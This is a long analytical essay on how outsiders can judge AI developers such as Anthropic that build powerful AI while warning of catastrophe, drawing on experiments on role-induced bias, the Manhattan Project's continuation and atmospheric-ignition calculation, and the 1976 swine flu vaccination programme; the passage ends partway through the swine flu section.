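# How Outsiders Can Check AI Developers That Act on Sincere Fears of Catastrophe

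## Why sincerity does not settle whether a belief is well founded

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In May 2023 the heads of all three signed a one-sentence public statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but their companies kept building. Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, gives the danger as a reason to build. It argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier rather than leave it to those who care less, and it earns its revenue by acting on that conclusion.

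A catastrophe belief is a conviction that a very large harm is coming, which the believer treats as a reason to take a risk now. Such beliefs are older than AI. Many physicists joined the atomic bomb project because they feared a German bomb. In 1976 the US government vaccinated tens of millions of people against an influenza pandemic that never came. Virologists have since made dangerous flu strains in the laboratory to prepare for natural ones. Each time, outsiders had to judge a frightening claim while knowing much less than the people who made it.

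Ivan Sascha Sheehan, a dean at the University of Baltimore, described the AI version of the problem in a February 2026 RealClearMarkets opinion piece, *Anthropic's Altruism and Strategic Interest*. He wrote that Anthropic warns of civilizational danger while building the models most likely to cause it, and he suspected that its altruism and its commercial interest fit together too well. He may be right, but he treats several different things that could be wrong with the company's position as one.

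### Sincerity, truth and evidence

A company's leaders may sincerely believe that a catastrophe is coming and that their work makes it less likely. Their sincerity does not settle whether these beliefs are true or well founded. A belief is well founded if what the leaders know supports it, whatever they stand to gain from it.

The mathematician W. K. Clifford gave the classic illustration in 1877. A shipowner is about to send an old ship to sea full of emigrants. He doubts its condition, but repairs would be expensive, so he talks himself out of his doubts by dwelling on all the voyages the ship has survived. He is untroubled as he watches it leave. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford granted that the man was sincere but argued that he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had. Clifford added that the man would have been just as guilty if the ship had come home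 safely.

A well-founded belief can also turn out to be false. A household that insures against a fire and never has one made no mistake. With catastrophes, waiting may never show who was right, because a disaster that somebody averted looks, from outside, much like one that was never coming. Any answer would come too late to guide decisions.

Sincerity is the easiest of these matters to investigate, which may be why so many arguments about AI companies are about it. People show conviction by what they give up, such as a salary or a stake in a company. Such a sacrifice is good evidence that a person is sincere, but people have given up everything for mistaken beliefs, so it is almost no evidence that the belief is true.

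An AI developer's position also differs from that of the shipowner, whose convenient belief was that there was no danger. The developer believes that the danger is great and that the right response is to go ahead. Only the second belief is convenient, and evidence for the first does not by itself support it.

### The argument for building what one fears

Written out, the case for building has four premises.

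1. The danger is real: advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. The technology will come anyway, whether or not this developer builds it.
3. This developer is safer than its rivals.
4. Its influence over how everyone builds AI lowers the risk by more than its presence raises the risk by speeding things up.

Strictly speaking, the conclusion depends on premise 4, and premises 2 and 3 are mostly reasons for believing it. If the technology were avoidable, speeding it up would do more harm, and if the developer were no safer than its rivals, its influence would do little good.

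The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. A company that sincerely fears catastrophe estimates that joining the race will cut the chance of one by 3 percentage points, because rivals will copy its safety methods and governments will take its advice. It also estimates that the added competition will make everyone hurry and raise the chance by 2 points. The company joins because it expects a net reduction of 3 − 2 = 1 point. If the benefit is actually half what it estimated, the net reduction is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so joining raises the chance of catastrophe by half a point, even though the company's values and fear are the same.

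Joining does net harm if the company's true influence is less than two-thirds of its estimate, even if it is more than half. The expected benefit is a small difference between two guesses, so errors in both affect it. If the company has overestimated its influence and underestimated the cost, smaller errors are enough. With a true influence of 2.4 points and a true cost of 2.5, for example, joining does slight harm.

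This calculation does not include the size of the danger. Two people may disagree about whether the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent or 50 percent and still agree on whether one more developer raises or lowers it. A company can therefore be sincere and right about premise 1 and still be wrong to build.

Outsiders dispute the other premises too. Critics of the claim that the technology was coming anyway point to the years before ChatGPT, when Google had invented the underlying technique but did not put effort comparable to OpenAI's into scaling it up. They argue that some of Anthropic's founders, who had led the scaling of language models at OpenAI, helped create the race that they later gave as their reason for competing. Defenders can answer that this argument is about 2019, and that one developer's withdrawal would change much less now that several well-funded companies are racing in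 at least two countries. I think the defenders have the stronger argument for now, though they could have given the same answer, a little less convincingly, at every earlier stage.

OpenAI began in 2015 partly as a safer alternative to Google, and Anthropic began as a safer alternative to OpenAI. Each may have been right about its rivals, but each also added a competitor. Every new competitor speeds up development further, and it is hard to see how influence would build up in the same way. A comparison with rivals also goes out of date, and Anthropic's later changes to its own safety policy bear on whether its claim to be safer still holds.

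### How a role shapes a judgement

Both estimates in the sum depend on judgement, and the people making them work for the company. Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence in a way that favours a wanted conclusion, usually without knowing it. It is hard to isolate in ordinary life because people mostly choose their side and may have good reasons for their choice. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning sides at random. If two groups see the same evidence and differ only in their assigned side, any systematic difference in their beliefs must come from that assignment.

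In the 1990s Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues ran experiments using a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000 after an accident. Two participants, one playing the plaintiff and one the defendant, read the same 27 pages of testimony. Each guessed what a real judge had awarded on the same papers, with a reward for a close guess, and then they tried to settle. The judge had awarded $30,560. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) reported in *Creating Convergence* that in their earlier experiments the plaintiffs' guesses had averaged almost twice the defendants'.

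*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor 2006) describes a version of the experiment in which some pairs learned their roles before reading the file, while others read the file and made their guesses first. The idea was that people find it easier to read evidence in a slanted way than to revise a fair estimate they have already made. Babcock and colleagues concluded that this slant caused negotiations to fail. Someone who joins an AI developer before reading the next year's evidence about its models is reading in the worse order, like the pairs who learned their roles first.

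Telling participants about the bias did not help. They expected their opponents to show it and thought themselves immune. Listing the weaknesses of their own case did help. In the 1997 experiment, researchers asked half of 49 pairs of business students to do this before guessing. The gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses averaged $4,676 among the pairs who made the list and $21,783 among the others. Four percent of the pairs with the list failed to settle, compared with 35 percent of those without it. The sample was small, and some students may have guessed what the experimenters hoped to see, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact figures.

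Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, later tested a vaguer prompt in a classroom exercise in which 391 law students argued a mock Supreme Court case as counsel for one side or sat as justices. Over 50 percent of the students who argued for the petitioner predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with under 20 percent of those who argued for the respondent. The figure for the justices was in between. In most of the classes, the students had held their roles for 40 minutes or less. Just before the students predicted, Spamann reminded some of them that they were now giving a neutral opinion and no longer acting as advocates, but the reminder had no detectable effect.

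Students in a classroom have little practice and little to lose. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports an experiment with professionals whose work depends on independence, 139 auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms. Each auditor read five difficult cases. Half read that the company under audit had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those working for the investor. The difference is modest, and it was not statistically significant on a second measure, the auditors' own valuations. But the effect may have been weaker than it would be in practice, because the client was imaginary and the auditors had good reason to be on guard. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of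 them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, a firm that had collapsed after a criminal conviction.

Two further experiments by Moore and colleagues tested whether people's private judgments were more accurate. Participants advised either the buyer or the seller of a company, then gave a confidential valuation. They earned extra pay if it was close to an expert panel's valuation of $14 million. In the first experiment, sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuation by about $0.13 million, but they were $4.2 million below the experts. In the second, 57 percent of advisers bet that they were within $1.5 million of the panel, but only 25 percent were.

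How the advisers were paid made no significant difference. Even those on a flat fee, who gained nothing from a high or a low price, favoured their client, so working for somebody was enough to bias them. That ought to worry a nonprofit laboratory or a campaign group about as much as it worries a company. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use the term "moral seduction" for their theory of why professionals so often fail to notice how a conflict of interest has affected them.

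The best evidence on the size of such effects outside the laboratory comes from competitive debating. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, where the organisers assign sides at random and allow 15 minutes to prepare. Just before speaking, each debater estimated the probability that certain factual statements, each helpful to one side, were true. The two sides' estimates differed by about 7 percentage points. The gap was about 6 points when debaters judged how teams on their side would do in other rooms.

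Hearing the other side for an hour did not close these gaps, although debaters could then name more arguments against their own position. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect. Experienced debaters showed about half the gap on matters of fact but were no less overconfident about their side. Debaters whose beliefs matched the side they drew also scored better, which suggests that the habit survives partly because people are more persuasive when they believe what they are arguing. For example, a founder who believes the pitch may well raise more money than one who doesn't.

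Still, these effects were only about a fifth of the average size in comparable laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues also report that an exact replication of one of the mock-lawsuit experiments found effects about half as large as the original, so the older, larger estimates probably overstate the effect. A shift of a few points will not make a strong case weak, but it can easily change the result of a close one, such as the sum in the invented example.

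These experiments don't measure the bias of anyone at an AI company. Employees there have had years with the evidence, where the debaters had minutes, and their careers and shares depend on the answer. The extra time might improve their judgement, but the larger stake might distort it. Spamann also doubts that "motivated reasoning" is the right name for what these experiments find, because the slant persists after the role has ended and the motive has gone. People may instead build a coherent story around the arguments they have rehearsed. The mechanism matters less than the result to an outsider deciding how far to rely on a company's judgement.

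### What a motive does and does not prove

Having a motive to believe something does not make it false. A drug company profits when people believe that its vaccine works, but the vaccine may still work. If Anthropic would like premise 4 to be true, somebody else should check it.

Critics have motives too. Rival companies and their investors want fewer rules. Safety campaigners raise money and gain standing when the danger looks large and the companies look reckless. Academics who built careers on other approaches to AI have reasons to hope the current one disappoints, and columnists need someone to criticize. Many of these people earn nothing directly from their opinions, but that was also true of the advisers on a flat fee.

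Profit gives a developer a reason to believe that its own participation in AI development is good for the world. It gives a much weaker reason to believe that AI might kill everyone, a belief also held by people who want all frontier development stopped and would gain nothing from a company's success. Outsiders can therefore give more weight to a developer's word about the danger than to its claim that its participation helps.

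Another example with invented numbers shows roughly how much weight a company's word deserves on the remedy. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the company's presence makes the world safer. The probability that its leaders will say it does is 95 percent if that is true, and 90 percent if it is false and they are honestly mistaken. Hearing them say it should raise the outsider's estimate from 50 percent to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 percent. The leaders are sincere in both cases, but their statement carries almost no information because they would very likely have made it even if it were false.

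### Rival readings of the developers

People who have watched the same companies for years disagree about what drives them, and four readings are common.

Anthropic's leaders hold that they are sincere and right. The company's constitution for its model Claude calls Anthropic's position "peculiar" and defends the choice to develop a potentially dangerous technology as a calculated bet. Some outsiders agree, at least enough to act on it. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers aimed at large global problems, has recommended jobs at Anthropic.

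Others think the leaders are sincere but biased. This view is common among AI safety researchers, including some who are friendly to the company. They find coordinated deception implausible at a firm with so many employees who left OpenAI over safety. They worry more about ordinary self-serving judgement, which does not feel like deception to the people doing it. A harsher version of this view is based on competition. Investors and suppliers of computing power pay for growth, so a developer that gave up too much growth for safety would fall behind the frontier. The developers still there would then behave like profit-seekers, whatever their leaders believed.

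A third camp thinks the warnings are marketing. The linguist Emily Bender and other academic critics of the industry have argued that talk of doom makes the product look impressive, since a machine that could end the world must be very capable. Sheehan leans toward this view when he writes in RealClearMarkets that Anthropic exists to make its founders billionaires, though he also allows that the company may be more earnest than its competitors. Marketing probably isn't the whole explanation, because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was co-writing research on AI accidents in 2016, five years before the company existed. It better explains why a company keeps repeating a belief that its founders already had.

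Sheehan's main charge, however, is that Anthropic supports regulation to shut out competitors. He argues that a company then valued at $380 billion can pay for audits and licences, while a small entrant cannot. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of much the same thing in October 2025. The argument has force against rules that apply to every developer, but much less against rules that apply only to the largest, because small entrants then bear none of the cost. Sheehan relies on a general claim about how regulation has worked in other industries and does not examine any particular AI law.

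Much of the evidence people cite about a company's motives fits several explanations. A company would lobby for rules if it sincerely feared its product, but also if it wanted to keep out competitors. Its behaviour is better evidence of its motives when the safe choice and the profitable choice differ, but outsiders seldom see those situations clearly.

### What each outsider can see and do

The public sees what companies publish, whether by choice or because the law requires it, and what journalists and departing employees reveal. People can vote, complain, switch to a competitor, and sue after they are harmed. But the public has no stop power, which is the authority of a named person or body to halt a project or release, not just advise on it.

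Regulators can see more, but only as much as a statute lets them demand, and requiring developers to file a document with an agency does not by itself let the agency block a model. Agency staff also tend to rely on the developer for technical explanations, so they often receive the evidence with the company's framing.

Some companies have added a mission guardian, a person or body meant to protect the mission even against investors. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its directors. The trustees do not run the company, so if they came to doubt premise 4, their main recourse would be to elect different directors, which is a slow way to stop a release.

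The board is the best placed of these bodies. Directors can call for internal documents, question staff, dismiss the chief executive and refuse to approve a plan. But they get most of their information from the managers they are supposed to check, and once they have approved a strategy, they have their own interest in defending it.

Directors' legal duties depend partly on the company's legal form. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. OpenAI's for-profit company has been one since 2025. Under the law of Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the benefit named in the charter. At least every two years, the company must report to its shareholders on how it has promoted that benefit.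 The statute does not require the company to publish the report or have an outsider check it.

The corporate form lets directors put safety ahead of profit and protects them from shareholders who object, but it requires very little of them. A board meets its duty if its decision is informed, disinterested and one that some person of sound judgement would approve. Directors who sincerely accept the four premises and have read the papers would pass that test even if the calculation in premise 4 contradicted their conclusion. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must together hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Directors must also weigh the interests of the people a catastrophe would harm, but the statute gives those people no right to sue them.

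## The atomic bomb project after its first reason had gone

The Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb, answered to no independent board or regulator. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By December 1944, American intelligence officers had good evidence that there would be no German bomb, but the work continued, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki the following August. The project is therefore a test of whether people stop a risky activity when their stated reason for it no longer holds.

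### Why the fear was reasonable

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written by the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible and that German research had begun. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) lists what else American scientists knew or believed by the summer of 1942. Germany had stopped exporting uranium from occupied Czechoslovakia. It had captured Belgian ore, advanced laboratories in Paris and Copenhagen, and Europe's only working plant for heavy water, which can help sustain a chain reaction in uranium. It also had Werner Heisenberg, one of the greatest living physicists. He had turned down every job offered to him on a tour of the United States in 1939, and most of his hosts concluded that he meant to serve Germany in the coming war.

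Some of the intelligence on Germany was wrong. Szilard passed on a third-hand report that the Germans already had a chain reaction going, and by July 1942 Arthur Compton, who led the early bomb research from Chicago, thought there was reliable information that they did. In June he had warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. Also in June, the German uranium committee decided that separating the isotopes for a bomb was too hard to attempt in wartime and turned to reactors instead.

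Compton could not have known about the German decision, and Houghton is right to call the fear reasonable. Ignoring a real German bomb could have been far worse than preparing for an imaginary one. But the scientists' reasoning had a weakness, because much of their alarm in 1942 came from their own progress. They assumed the Germans had made the same discoveries, so each American success made the German threat look larger, even when nobody had learned anything new about Germany.

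The government had no organised way of finding out until 1943, when it put General Leslie Groves in charge of atomic intelligence. Groves also ran the Manhattan Project, so the officer building the bomb was responsible for checking whether its main justification still held.

### What the Alsos mission found

Groves's investigators, known as the Alsos mission, followed the Allied armies across Europe. Their chief scientist was Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist who knew many German physicists personally. He knew nothing about the American bomb, so he could not give its secrets away if the Germans captured him.

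The mission's commander, Boris Pash, entered Strasbourg on 25 November 1944 and found several German physicists hiding in a hospital, dressed as medical staff. They told him little, but they had left letters and notes in their offices and homes. Most of these papers contained ordinary gossip between colleagues, but they showed that as late as August 1944 the Germans had only recently begun work on a reactor and had not separated a useful amount of uranium-235, the isotope needed for a uranium bomb. Goudsmit judged that the Germans had got about as far as the Americans had by 1940.

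He and Pash reported to Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research. Bush told General Walter Bedell Smith, chief of staff to the Allied commander, Dwight Eisenhower. According to Houghton, Smith asked whether he should press for a faster offensive, accepting more casualties, to end the war before Germany had a bomb. Bush answered that Eisenhower could take another couple of years if he needed them. Groves also accepted the finding, though in a March 1945 letter to the head of army intelligence he wrote only that it "tends to confirm our conclusion that the Germans are now behind us".

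Smith could use the news at once because he had a decision that depended on it. Nobody seems to have settled in advance what the bomb project should do if Germany turned out to be far behind, and work continued as before at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that was designing the weapon. The laboratory could change quickly when it had to. Wilson describes in *A Reluctant Division Leader* how its managers had reorganized the experimental physics division into two that August, after learning that plutonium atoms split spontaneously at a high rate. One of the new divisions had to develop a different design for the plutonium bomb.

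The Alsos mission also continued after its original purpose was gone. Groves's chief intelligence aide had planned to end its atomic work once it was clear that Germany had made no progress, and Goudsmit wrote to his wife that he might be home around Christmas. Instead, the mission received more staff and two forward bases, and its main task became keeping German uranium and scientists out of Soviet hands. Citing Pash's memoir, Houghton adds that uranium ore Alsos had recovered in Belgium and France went into the Hiroshima bomb.

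### Who left, and why others stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, joined the project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. In March 1944 he heard Groves remark over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then doing much of the fighting against Germany. Rotblat wrote in *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he published in 1985, that he felt this as the betrayal of an ally. When he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had given up their bomb project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

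Rotblat wondered why the others had stayed. The most common reason he heard was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some colleagues thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed with him but feared for their careers. He believed that most had no moral scruples about it.

After Rotblat gave notice, the head of security at Los Alamos produced a thick file of allegations that he was a Soviet spy. Rotblat easily disproved them, but the security chief still forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving. The agreed story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

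Many of his colleagues may not have known what he knew. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson’s Interview*, recorded in 1982, Wilson said the scientists understood how little progress Germany had made on a bomb only at the end of the war. Wilson was a division leader by then, so junior staff are unlikely to have known more. But early in 1945 he could see that Germany was losing, and he called a meeting to ask why they were still making a bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, warned him that army security would make trouble for him. About twenty people came anyway, and so did Oppenheimer, who dominated the discussion.

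The scientists decided to continue. The United Nations was about to hold its founding conference in San Francisco, and they argued that governments should not design the peace without knowing that such a weapon existed. They suspected that the military would otherwise keep it secret. Wilson himself called this conclusion a "rationalization". The conference opened on 25 April and the delegates signed the charter on 26 June, before the first test on 16 July. The scientists kept working after the conference ended, and still hoped more broadly that a demonstration would lead to a sounder peace.

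### Whether the first reason was ever the real one

The project continued after the German threat had gone, but this does not show that fear of Germany had never driven it. Some of the scientists did not know that Germany had failed, so their staying shows nothing about what they would have done had they known. Even Rotblat stayed for months after he began to doubt that the Germans could succeed because, as he explained in an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he could not rule out their finding a shortcut. People also start things for one reason and continue for another without having lied about the first.

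The inference is a little stronger for the people in charge, because of what Groves said at dinner. But we have that 1944 remark from one man's memory forty years later, and it is poor evidence of why Roosevelt backed the research in 1941. Better evidence comes from decisions that made sense only if the fear was real. The Allies sent saboteurs to blow up the Norwegian heavy-water plant, and Smith was prepared to accept heavier casualties to beat a German bomb. The project's survival does show that by 1945 its leaders no longer needed the German threat as a reason to go on.

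Defenders of the decision reply that the project had acquired a new purpose, ending the war with Japan. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944, before Strasbourg, that they might use the bomb against the Japanese. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, describes a gradual shift from Germany to Japan, and from building a deterrent to building a first-strike weapon. The war in the Pacific was still killing enormous numbers of people, so an official who had asked in December 1944 whether to continue could reasonably have answered yes.

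However, using the bomb against Japan needed its own justification. The project had been meant as protection against a German bomb, but American intelligence had dismissed Japan as an atomic threat because it lacked the uranium, the industry and enough physicists. Japan had no bomb, so the United States would be introducing the weapon rather than responding to one. A scientist could support the bomb as protection against Germany and still oppose using it on Japan, which is roughly what Szilard did.

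There is little sign that anyone with the power to stop the project re-examined it on these terms. The Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on atomic policy, assumed the project would finish the bomb and considered how to use it. On 1 June 1945, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), the committee concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Wilson's group had asked why the work was continuing, but it had no power to stop it. The evidence suggests that the people in charge replaced the project's reason without reconsidering whether to continue, though the new reason may have survived a proper review.

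### Where the objections went

Compton told his staff in Chicago about the committee's findings on 2 June. This set off a burst of activity there, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. By 11 June, a committee of seven there had completed a reply, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). The physicist James Franck chaired the group, which included Szilard and Glenn Seaborg, co-discoverer of plutonium. They expected that other countries might have atomic bombs within ten years. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and ruin the chance of an international agreement to prevent one. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb first.

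Franck took the report to Washington for Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, but officials told him that Stimson was away, so he left it with an aide. Compton attached a note objecting that the report ignored the lives that using the bomb might save. Compton then took copies to Los Alamos for Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, who with him made up the Interim Committee's scientific panel. The four replied on 16 June that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. They may have been right, but all four had helped lead the project to build the bomb whose use they were judging.

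Szilard then petitioned the president, in a document dated 17 July with 70 signatures from the Chicago laboratory. The signers wrote that they had feared an atomic attack on the United States and that Germany's defeat had removed that danger. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the detailed terms, and even then to weigh his moral responsibility. Szilard sent the petition through official channels, first to Compton and then to Groves. Groves's office held it until 1 August before passing it to Stimson's. Truman was abroad for the Potsdam conference, and there is no evidence that he saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer had refused to let anyone circulate it.

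Neither document asked the government to abandon the bomb. By the summer of 1945 even the dissenters were arguing about its use, because the time to stop the project had passed while most of them were still working on it.

### Whether the explosion could ignite the air

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised another danger, that a nuclear explosion might ignite the whole atmosphere, whatever its makers intended. The explosion would heat the surrounding air, perhaps enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse and release energy. That energy might heat the next layer of air until it fused too, and so on. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that Teller took the worry to colleagues including Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Bethe soon concluded that it could not happen.

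The fullest early version of the argument is a secret report, LA-602, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It appeared in August 1946, a year after the war, though some popular accounts date it to six months before the first test. It is not clear how closely it follows the reasoning the physicists relied on in 1945.

The calculation compares two rates. Fusion adds energy to the hot air, while fast electrons lose it by giving off radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. The burning can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it, so the safety factor is

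safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production,

and the atmosphere is safe as long as this stays above 1. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists assumed that practically every collision between them would cause a reaction. Even then the factor never fell below about 1.6. It came that close only at a temperature of around 100 billion degrees.

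No bomb could produce that temperature in enough air. The report estimates that the fire would need a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius to start. Heating it would take over a thousand tonnes of nuclear explosive, even if all of it split and all of its energy went into the air. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium, of which less than one kilogram split. In a larger fireball, further radiation losses would put the reaction out. Yet the report acknowledges that some more complicated form of burning remained a distant possibility, and it recommends more work because the argument was complex and the experimental basis poor.

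Compton left two accounts of how much risk he would have accepted. In his 1956 memoir he wrote that it would be better to live as slaves of the Nazis than to risk ending humanity, which suggests that no chance was acceptable. Three years later the novelist Pearl Buck reported from an interview that his limit had been about three in a million, and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. A three-in-a-million chance of killing the 2.3 billion or so people alive in 1945 amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, without counting later generations. No surviving calculation gives such a probability, and Bethe always denied that there had been any real chance.

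Turning a safety factor of 1.6 into a probability requires some estimate of how likely the calculation is to be wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in a thousand such calculations contains a serious mistake, and that the chance of disaster in those cases is 1 percent. The chance of disaster from a mistake is then 0.001 × 0.01, or ten in a million, which is more than three times Compton's reported limit. Designers at Los Alamos did make a serious mistake in 1954, when they expected about 6 megatons from a hydrogen bomb test and got 15. They had wrongly assumed that one of the lithium isotopes in the fuel would contribute almost nothing.

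The physicists were right that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, and a 1979 study at another American weapons laboratory ruled out ignition of the air or the oceans under any circumstances. But before the first test, only people inside the project had checked the argument. Robert Serber, who was present when Teller raised the question, recalled that it later got into a document sent to Washington, where from time to time somebody noticed it and sent it back to the physicists who had already answered it.

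By the time of the test, people on the project were joking about the danger. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* describes Fermi taking mock bets on whether the explosion would wipe out all life on Earth. But the flash lasted longer than James Conant, a chemist who helped oversee the project, had expected, and for a moment he thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

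An outside challenge came only in 1946, when the public knew about the bomb and the navy was preparing an underwater test. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel-winning Harvard physicist with no expertise in nuclear reactions, wrote to Bethe that the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider. Bethe published an explanation for general readers that same month.

### What secrecy did to outside checks

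There was a good reason for secrecy, at least at first. Wellerstein, in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013), argues that much of it was meant to keep Germany from finding out, and it succeeded. Captured German physicists did not believe the news about Hiroshima. Heisenberg suggested that "some dilettante in America who knows very little about it" had bluffed the authorities.

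Secrecy also kept the press, the courts and Congress from checking the project. Newspapers could not report on it, and nobody could sue over a danger they did not know about. Congress voted the money, but only a handful of its leaders knew what it was for. In 1943 Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, asked about a huge plant being built in Washington State to make plutonium. Stimson asked him to leave it alone, and he did. As vice-president he still knew almost nothing about the bomb. Stimson and Groves gave him his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, thirteen days after he became president, when Germany was close to surrender and the first test was less than three months away.

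## The 1976 swine flu vaccination programme

The swine flu programme of 1976 was far more open than the bomb project. A New York Times reporter sat in on the meeting where the government's advisers recommended a vaccine, Congress held hearings, and President Gerald Ford announced the plan to the press himself. The officials who proposed the programme feared a repeat of the 1918 influenza pandemic and did not stand to make money from it. In about ten weeks, the programme vaccinated more than 40 million Americans against a disease that never spread. Outsiders could follow most of the decision as it happened, but the officials never said what evidence would make them change their plan.

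### From one army camp to the whole country

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, fell ill with respiratory infections. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified the virus in four of the cases, including his, as swine flu.

The fullest account of what followed is *The Swine Flu Affair*, by the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg, whom the next administration's health secretary asked to draw lessons from the episode. The book explains why the CDC was alarmed. The virus seemed to have passed from person to person, and few people under 50 were likely to have any protection. Experts believed that a related virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed some 20 million people worldwide, including half a million in the United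 States. Many experts also thought another pandemic was nearly due. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading influenza specialist, had just argued in the New York Times that one came every eleven years, based on outbreaks in 1946, 1957 and 1968.

By March, investigators had found 13 cases at Fort Dix, and blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus. Investigators found no spread between people anywhere else. The virus might have died out in humans, or it might have been spreading unnoticed, with a larger outbreak to come the next winter.

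On 10 March the CDC's director, David Sencer, presented the evidence to the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. Its members were outside experts, but Sencer controlled their nomination and chaired the meeting. They agreed that a pandemic was possible. Most privately put the chance between 2 and 20 percent, though nobody gave a figure aloud. They also had to hurry, because manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished the next winter's supply. Sencer and J. Donald Millar, who ran the programme under him, recall in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006) that the industry normally slaughtered its roosters at this point, which would have delayed any new vaccine for months.

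Sencer finished a memorandum for his superiors three days later. He offered four options and recommended the most ambitious, in which the federal government would buy vaccine for everyone, and state health departments and private doctors would give it. The aim was to vaccinate 213 million people in three months for about $134 million. Sencer described widespread swine flu as a "strong possibility" and the choice as "go or no go". He added that an administration could survive wasted money more easily than needless deaths. One of Ford's aides later called the memorandum "a gun to our head", because somebody would leak it if the president said no.

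David Mathews, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, asked how likely a pandemic was, and an official told him the probability was unknown. Mathews decided that any chance above zero was enough reason to act. That day he wrote to the budget director that the 1918 virus was coming back and was projected to kill a million Americans. Five days earlier, most of the committee had privately thought a pandemic of any kind was unlikely.

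Mathews exaggerated the danger, but the CDC had supplied the comparison with the 1918 pandemic. The second fact listed in Sencer's memorandum, which Neustadt and Fineberg reprint, is that the new virus was related to the one implicated in that pandemic, and the memorandum gives the American death toll in 1918 as 450,000. Sencer and Millar nevertheless blame Mathews's office for invoking 1918, which they say the CDC had deliberately played down.

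Ford wanted to hear from scientists before deciding. On 24 March he met a group that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, rival developers of the polio vaccines. Everyone supported going ahead in a show of hands, and nobody spoke when he asked for objections. He then offered to hear doubts privately and waited in the Oval Office. One expert later regretted not telling him to delay vaccinating until the threat was real. Several assumed that Ford had already decided and had invited them only for show, though he seems to have wanted their advice.

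Ford announced the programme straight after the meeting, with Salk and Sabin beside him. That evening, CBS reported that some doctors and public health officials thought the programme was premature but were afraid to say so publicly. Some of the network's sources worked at the CDC. Congress approved the funding within three weeks.

### The question the committee did not answer

Russell Alexander, a professor of public health at the University of Washington, thought doctors should be slow to put foreign material into 200 million people. According to the New York Times reporter Harold Schmeck, Alexander had asked at the 10 March meeting at what point the government would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead, and how that point would depend on the progress of the disease and of the preparations.

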